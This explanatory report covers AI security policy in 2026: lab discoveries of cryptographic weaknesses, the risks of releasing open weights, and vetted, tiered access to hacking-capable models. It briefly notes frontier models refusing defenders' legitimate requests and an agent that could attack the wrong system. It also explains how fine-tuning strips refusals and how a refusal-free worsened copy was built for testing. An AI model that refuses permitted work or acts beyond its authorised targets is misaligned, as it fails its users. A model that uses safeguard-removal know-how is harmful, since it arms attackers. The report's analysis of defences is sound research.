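Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an intruder to solve. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used on the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

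The two companies found the weaknesses separately and within months of each other. A third team could find them too, so neither company could have kept them secret for long by staying silent.

#### The reported pause

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly wanted AI developers to slow down as well as keep their work secret. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause, and some officials feared that China might steal the work.

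Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Two unnamed sources quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said all three companies had complied, Anthropic in October and Google in November. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, and by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

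The agency is also considering lasting rules, according to the same two sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see important findings first. The sources didn't establish whether these would be legal requirements. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government could classify their work and forbid them to see it.

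#### Careful disclosure without slower research

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts secrecy about some results but opposes halting the research. She argues that researchers should disclose a dangerous discovery carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond. But people trust an encryption system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so those attempts have to continue. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so slowing honest research would not stop adversaries from making the same one. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

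Anthropic's own decisions show how disclosure can vary with the danger. On 30 November it published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, but withheld the other weaknesses. Goldwasser explains that the published attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems. Publishing it meets Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because attackers can do almost nothing with it, while designers can start strengthening their systems.

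The best argument for a pause in AI research into cryptography is that a discovery can't be stolen before anyone has made it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, replies that a thief could steal the model's weights and use them to make the discovery. He expects a pause to delay discoveries by between a few months and a year or two, after which Chinese developers could find the weaknesses themselves. In the meantime, defenders would not know what was about to break. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of a discovery were bad enough, and he supports letting the government decide. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

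Warning the public has a drawback too, because attackers learn from the warning that there is something to find, much as Flerov did from the silence of American journals. But without a warning, few organisations would hurry to replace encryption that still appears to work. The government's announcement on 2 December led Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to speed up their moves to stronger encryption.

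Banning only the dangerous part of the research would also be hard. Sam Altman, who thinks the government is right to take charge of the matter, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that people who design new encryption have to look for ways to attack it. Some of those attacks may also work on older systems that banks and websites still use.

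## Models whose weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to do most of its work to prevent misuse before release. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI can still publish the cryptography findings they are withholding.

### What the developer gives up

The Beijing company Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and through a programming interface, on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and it did so on that date.

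Until then, Moonshot could vet, monitor and cut off users, as any other host can. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't need an account and can pass the file to people Moonshot doesn't know. The model runs on their machines and sends nothing back, so Moonshot wouldn't notice if one of them used it to attack forty companies in a day.

Updates also stop preventing misuse once the weights are public. If Moonshot finds a jailbreak, it can fix its hosted copy and publish new weights. People usually install security fixes to protect themselves, but a fix to a model's safeguards protects other people, so anyone misusing the model will keep the old version. Likewise, nobody who wants the model for an attack will delete it when asked.

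The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that a model is hard to monitor once its weights are public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards and on telling people who build on the model about its risks.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its trained refusals, but can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps (small adjustments to the weights) of further training. Developers usually add these safeguards after the model has learned nearly everything it knows, and this late training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for another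 purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so a developer learns little about the danger by counting how often the original refuses. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers made a more dangerous copy of the model and tested that copy.

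In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, while largely preserving its other abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking, where it practised on contest puzzles.

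They compared the worsened copy with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than o3 at hacking.

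OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the worsened copy did not reach High in either field. This conclusion contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

This kind of test is much more informative than a count of refusals, but it measures only what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. The weights will still be available when someone invents better training methods or connects the model to better tools. A developer therefore needs to leave a margin below the level of danger it considers unacceptable, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

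### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model has never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach the model that information, not just remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this protects against misuse by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The training documents went through two stages of filtering. A program first searched them for terms on a blocklist drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the blocklist,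 about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models did badly on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later could withstand.

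These results are good, but they leave two large gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also so small that, even without filtering, they learned to answer only half the questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. A much larger model might use the remaining science to work out some of what the filter had removed.

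Removing only part of the material may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several collections of biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in that way. The model may have learned much the same biology from half of each collection as it would have from the whole.

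### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than weapons biology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, a great deal of extra training, and the model's ability to attack software rose steadily as the training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

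Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removal. Each version had three attempts per task to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux operating system. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open-weight model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
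| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The published model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%), and a harder test might show a wider difference, since the unfiltered model had little room to improve on this one. The published model is still far better at hacking than K3.

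One likely reason is that Moonshot started from K3, which already contained a lot of knowledge about software and its flaws, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained a model from scratch. The other is that repairing a program requires understanding how it works, which also helps in breaking into it. To remove much more of the hacking ability, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

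According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do. A model can meet that standard and still give the public abilities that other companies had restricted. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as the model that Anthropic had given only to trusted organisations in June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and it refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove.

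Other developers have done the opposite. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM 5.3, deliberately rewarded its model for finding security flaws. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A short delay gives a developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare, but users can remove any safeguards that Z.ai added this late in development.

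### Safeguards built to resist alteration

Some researchers are trying to make late safeguards harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Another disturbs the model's internal signals during training to provoke bad behaviour, so that it learns to behave well even then. O'Brien and colleagues compared both methods with their filtered models, and both failed after much less further training than the filtered models withstood.

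Circuit breaking was still useful alongside filtering, because it made the model less able to use dangerous information in a prompt. But none of the defences tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

A third method, TAR, was designed to survive tampering. Özcan and colleagues considered it promising in 2025, but earlier tests cited in *Deep Ignorance* had found that it resisted further training poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at other tasks. Özcan and colleagues also mention Deep-Lock, a scheme that might encrypt weights so that only people with a key could modify the model. That would suit a developer with a few trusted customers better than one that publishes its weights to everyone, since any one customer could leak the key.

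### Licences, hosting sites and cloud providers

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its legal rights and can use a licence to forbid certain uses. An identifiable company with something to lose will often comply. Kimi K3's licence, for example, puts commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Criminals are unlikely to obey a licence, and foreign armies may not either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military purposes.

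Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the largest. These sites can require users to identify themselves before downloading a model, and can decline to host versions modified to remove refusals. Hugging Face also works with a security company that scans models for hidden malicious code and has found weaknesses in thousands of them. The scans protect people who download models, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a clean model and misusing it.

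Cloud providers may have more influence over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and even at half a byte each they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users therefore have to rent machines or pay a company to run the model for them. That company can see and block requests, much as the original developer could. A company that only rents out machines usually knows who is paying but not what they are doing, although it can respond when a victim traces an attack to its network.

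These checks don't work against people who own enough hardware or choose a careless provider, and many useful models are small enough to run at home. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack with K3.1 Pro, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

### How much one more model adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most of the studies had skipped some steps, and that the evidence was too weak to show how much risk open-weight models added.

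Kimi K3 is a good example because the British and American governments' AI institutes tested it in July 2026, just before its weights came out. The figures below are from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

1. Identify the threat. Suppose an intruder has got into one computer at a small company and wants a model to take over the rest of the network.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack used in the test. GLM 5.2, until then the open-weight model best at hacking, got to step 11 on average.
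3. Consider existing defences. Many companies have software that raises an alarm and staff who respond to it. The test network had neither, so the results apply best to badly defended companies.
4. Measure what the new model adds. K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, it scored 32% against GLM 5.2's 24%, but never achieved the most serious result, running any code it liked.
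5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. The company can install fixes and divide its network so that one infected computer doesn't expose the others. It can also use K3 to look for weaknesses, if it has someone with the time and skill.
6. State the assumptions. The most important one here concerns closed models. The best American ones got to step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off their safeguards.

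The estimate of marginal risk depends on how well other companies' safeguards work, which the developer of an open-weight model can't control and may not know. If intruders can easily get past those safeguards, they already had better help than K3, and publishing it added almost no risk. If the safeguards usually hold, K3 gave unskilled intruders noticeably more help than any other model they could use.

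How much K3.1 Pro appears to have added also depends on the test. It scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test of writing attacks, which suggests that it added little, but it did better than any earlier open-weight model on AISI's simulated networks, which suggests that it added a lot.

Comparing each new model only with the best one already published can also hide a large change. Each developer can truthfully report a small step, but a few such steps may give the public a model that finishes an attack where earlier ones got stuck halfway. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed level of danger. OpenAI made both comparisons for gpt-oss, checking whether the worsened copy reached the High level and whether it went much beyond existing open-weight models.

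### The case for publishing

Outside researchers need open weights for some kinds of work, such as testing whether a safeguard survives tampering, because few companies let outsiders tamper with their closed models. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering changes inside them.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few companies. When Anthropic suspended Fable, every customer lost access at once. The suspension would not have affected a hospital or ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines. Competing companies can host the same open-weight model, which tends to keep prices down. The economic value of open weights is hard to estimate, though. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of AI models themselves, so they had to infer it from studies of open-source software.

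Public weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. The students in the cyber defence competition, whose legitimate requests closed models sometimes refused, could have used a model that didn't refuse. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and an organisation that has neglected its software for years may not start checking it just because a free tool is available.

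None of these benefits makes a mistake reversible. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe to publish. Publishing would bring a benefit worth 10 if it is safe and do harm worth 100 if it isn't, so on average the result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

Now suppose the developer offers hosted access for six months first, learns whether the model is dangerous, and publishes it only if it is safe. If the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 7, the average result is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, minus any harm people do through the hosted version. The numbers are invented, but they show why waiting can be worthwhile even when a model is probably safe.

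Waiting helps less if six months of hosted use wouldn't reveal the danger, or if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. The second is a real possibility, since Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues think developers should have more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them secret. They propose that the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before opening it up.

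Most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict sensitive records to approved scientists in a similar way. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and their developers would not release the weights.

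The proposal would preserve much of the research value of openness but less of the independence, because someone still decides who gets access. It also depends on every approved researcher keeping the weights secure. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A sandbox avoids that risk but rules out some experiments and costs money to run.

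Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to set the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. They also want the institutes to cooperate internationally, because anyone in the world can download a model.

Once a model is public, the remaining option is to protect the targets. Özcan and colleagues recommend national teams that watch for AI-assisted attacks, and closer checks on who buys laboratory equipment and the ingredients for chemical weapons. An attacker with a model's advice still needs the materials to make a weapon.

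## Vetting users and granting access in tiers

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can offer the model to different people on different terms. Toby Shevlane introduced this idea in 2022 as structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes it as giving people a model's capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. In the programmes of 2026, the provider also checks who a customer is and what they want to do, then unlocks a stronger model or removes some safeguards.

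### One applicant, from request to removal

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital group wants to know whether an intruder could break into its appointment system. A public model refuses to write a test attack, so she applies to Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026.

OpenAI checks the applicant's identity. It may also ask about her employer, the employer's security skills, the work she has in mind, and the workspace (the shared company account) where she plans to use the model. In deciding, OpenAI considers the risks of that work and whether she could also strengthen other people's security. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model.

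She also has to secure her account, because anyone who stole it would get the same access. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on protection against phishing, in which a fake login page captures a password. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Since 1 September every individual account has needed a hardware security key, a small device for logging in.

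After approval, the analyst gets either the ordinary model with looser blocking or a separately trained model that refuses less. She may test only systems her employer owns or she has explicit permission to test. She can't resell her access or build it into a product for customers, and the workspace must be reserved for internal security work. OpenAI still stores her requests as usual.

TechInformed reports that OpenAI's April action plan lists the steps the company can take if it detects abuse: stricter blocking, smaller quotas, a new login check, a move to a lower tier and, finally, removal.

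### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI's February pilot had two levels of access. Users could verify their identity to do riskier security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. On 14 April the company said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

By May there were three levels: GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a program to exploit the flaw, the ordinary model refused and offered to help detect it instead. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the program and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refused to attack a live address.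 GPT-5.5-Cyber did that too, breaking into a test service. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the external systems that block security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at some kinds of attack. The company measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

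| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Joining Blue makes almost no difference on these requests, because the model still has its trained refusals. The test doesn't measure the more routine work that Blue is meant to help with, such as investigating a break-in. Defenders needed that help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models.

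In Red, the model fails to complete only one advanced request in twenty, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse. The company acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risks from both misuse and the model's own behaviour. For example, an honest customer's agent could attack the wrong system, so OpenAI advises customers to run security work in closed environments and review the agent's actions.

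### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use across the programme.

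In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many were in sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

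Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a week later, are two configurations of the same model, according to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the release. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

This arrangement lets Anthropic train one model for both the public and its vetted partners. It also leaves the restricted abilities in the public version, where a broad enough jailbreak could unlock them. A company could reduce that risk by training those abilities only into the restricted model, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it would then have another model to train and test.

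By October, Anthropic was ready to accept applications more widely, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply for it, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Red Team Access, for simulated attacks, is open only to organisations. Existing Glasswing members move to the third tier, Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require stricter identity checks and security.

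Every participant must let Anthropic retain data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. A consultant investigating a break-in at a law firm could find this hard to accept, because the firm's confidential files might end up in the prompts.

### Vetted access in biology

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for life sciences research. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States, after checking their intended use, governance and safety, according to IT Brief UK. Laboratories at US universities can now also apply through a separate plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Within an approved organisation, only approved people can use the model.

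OpenAI has a lower tier for biologists who need its general models rather than GPT-Rosalind. The company asks organisations for extra information about themselves and their proposed uses (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). It also pays for some developers to use GPT-Rosalind to prepare for epidemics, for example by modelling how a disease spreads (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

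Daybreak accepts individuals, but GPT-Rosalind is for institutions. One possible justification is that a laboratory usually has people responsible for biosafety, so a provider doesn't have to rely on one person's word. This requirement disadvantages scientists without a suitable employer. For example, a vaccine researcher at a university in Nairobi, even one with good reasons for wanting access, wouldn't qualify for the American academic plan.

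Toh and Jain propose access tiers for AI in general, with easy access to limited models for learning, more checks for research, and vetted, recorded access to the most powerful systems. They would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicated. A model for biological design would therefore need tighter control than an equally capable general model. Its users might have to register and prove their identity even if it could only design proteins.

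That would extend managed access to specialised biological models that a test of general ability might overlook. One of the checks could be asking for a biosafety certificate, as Wybitul suggests. But the tiers would work only for models that a developer hosts or shares under controlled conditions, not for biological models whose weights are already public.

### What an identity check can establish

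Anyone can claim in a prompt to have permission, as some students in the cyber defence competition did. A vetted account instead keeps that claim in a record that someone has checked.

The check can confirm who a user is and that they work for a real company. This makes it harder for banned users to return under another name, and gives investigators a lead after an attack. A user who passes the check may still misuse the model later. A qualified tester may take a bribe, and a criminal gang can register a security company with an office and a website.

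Even an accurate check will turn away many honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 20 of them plan an attack. If reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and, by mistake, 10% of everyone else, they would turn away 18 attackers and 998 honest people.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 2 | 18 |
| Honest | 8,982 | 998 |

Suppose vetting cuts the share of attackers from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 4,500 approved users, but 98% of the people it rejects are honest, and the two attackers who get through have a better tool than the public. People outside the companies can't easily replace these hypothetical numbers with real ones, because an attacker who passes the check looks like any other customer until something goes wrong.

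Vetting a person also doesn't show whether a particular job is legitimate. The hospital analyst may have permission to test the appointment system but not the insurance company's website. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. For websites, a provider could ask the customer to place a code on the site before testing it, as companies that issue security certificates do. That would prove the customer has some control over the site, but it wouldn't help with a stolen copy of someone's software.

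### Outsiders who were never applicants

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders gained access to it through a vendor. They hadn't applied for access, so a stricter application form wouldn't have stopped them. A provider that gives a model to vetted organisations also depends on the security of those organisations, their contractors and its own suppliers.

The danger grows with the number of members. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

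1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

with 50 members, and about 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows why Anthropic asked new members to meet security requirements first, and why OpenAI introduced hardware keys as it gave out more permissive models. A leak of hosted access is at least easier to contain than a leak of weights, as a provider that notices the intruders can shut them out.

### Why nobody could check nationality

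The US government's order of 12 June 2026 immediately barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign IP addresses wouldn't have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., when Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people.

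Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so that it could ask some users for a government identity document. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* argued that this was unlikely to bring the model back. A driver's licence, one of the documents it mentions, often doesn't show the holder's nationality. A passport does, but collecting and checking millions of them would take time, and many people don't have one.

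Business customers make vetting harder. One company account may serve thousands of employees, and some requests come from automated software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that access restrictions can apply to foreign staff and contractors who use a model through a company's internal tools. To comply, a customer might have to control who can use every tool connected to the model.

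The vetted Mythos 5 partners lost access too. Anthropic had judged whether those organisations could be trusted with a dangerous model, but now it needed to know the citizenship of each of their employees. A provider that expects nationality rules would have to collect that information in advance and hold sensitive records about people who have done nothing wrong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

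### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The Glasswing programme then had about 200 members, so even if only 100,000 needed access, it had reached about 1 in 500 of them.

When places are scarce, it makes sense to choose members by how many people an attack on them could affect, because a fix at Microsoft protects far more people than a fix at one clinic. But the clinic may run old software that none of the large partners uses. It also has fewer staff to write an application and may not meet the security requirements, even though it needs help because its security is weak.

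OpenAI's April plan would reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as managed security firms, which look after other organisations' systems. One capable firm could help dozens of clients that have no security staff. Under OpenAI's June rules, the firm could test a client's system with permission but couldn't give the client its access. TechInformed points out that this shifts more of the risk onto the intermediaries. Attackers already abuse the remote-control tools that such firms use. In one security company's data, such abuse made up 26% of detections, the largest share of any type of attack on clients' computers.

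The companies have also offered money and services. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source software and the addition of Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and engineers who work on site with operators of power grids and water systems.

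A scanning service may suit small defenders better than direct access, since a volunteer who maintains free software can get a list of its flaws without learning to use a hacking model. Anthropic also has fewer people to vet if users can't direct the model freely. But someone still has to check and repair the flaws, which Anthropic calls the bottleneck. Its fund helps with this, since the grants will pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, according to SecurityWeek.

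Both companies now accept independent researchers, though Anthropic limits them to its Defense Access tier. Someone who works alone to find flaws and reports them responsibly may therefore need an employer to use the tools for simulated attacks.

Foreign organisations have had uneven access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received Mythos Preview. But in September, Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards months earlier. Its absence matters outside Britain too, because independent testers can find weaknesses that a company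 has missed or has little reason to publicise.

### Whether companies should choose

The developer knows the model best, can change its safeguards within hours, and is the only party that can close an account on its servers. Vetted access would therefore be hard to run without the developer. Choosing who gets access is a separate job, and a developer has commercial reasons to favour some applicants over others.

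Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the model early may build products that its rivals can't match. Selective access also lets the developer earn money from a model that it considers too dangerous to sell to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the choices were fair. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold the names, since thieves could use a published list to work out where to look for access.

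Anthropic's later choices address some of this criticism. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory listing, shows the November model at the same price as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, so customers don't pay extra for the version without the safeguards. Security and life sciences organisations can apply through verification programmes, and large business customers can also use the model through Claude Security. Open applications are fairer than private lobbying, even if the company still decides who gets access.

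OpenAI's main reply is to admit more people. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking tools become widely available. On this view, restricting access to a small, carefully chosen group wastes that time. The reply is good but partial, because a larger programme still has to reject some people, and OpenAI still decides whom.

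Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access to them. Similarly, when Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large security projects. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants, and it wouldn't gain a customer with each approval. It would probably be slower, and governments also favour some applicants over others. For example, the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back in June were American.

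A company could adopt some of these protections without waiting for a new institution. It could publish its grounds for rejecting applicants, let someone outside the sales department hear appeals, and report how many applicants it turns down by country and organization size. The hospital analyst would then at least know whether to correct her application, find an intermediary or look for another model.

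## Monitoring use, blocking requests and closing accounts

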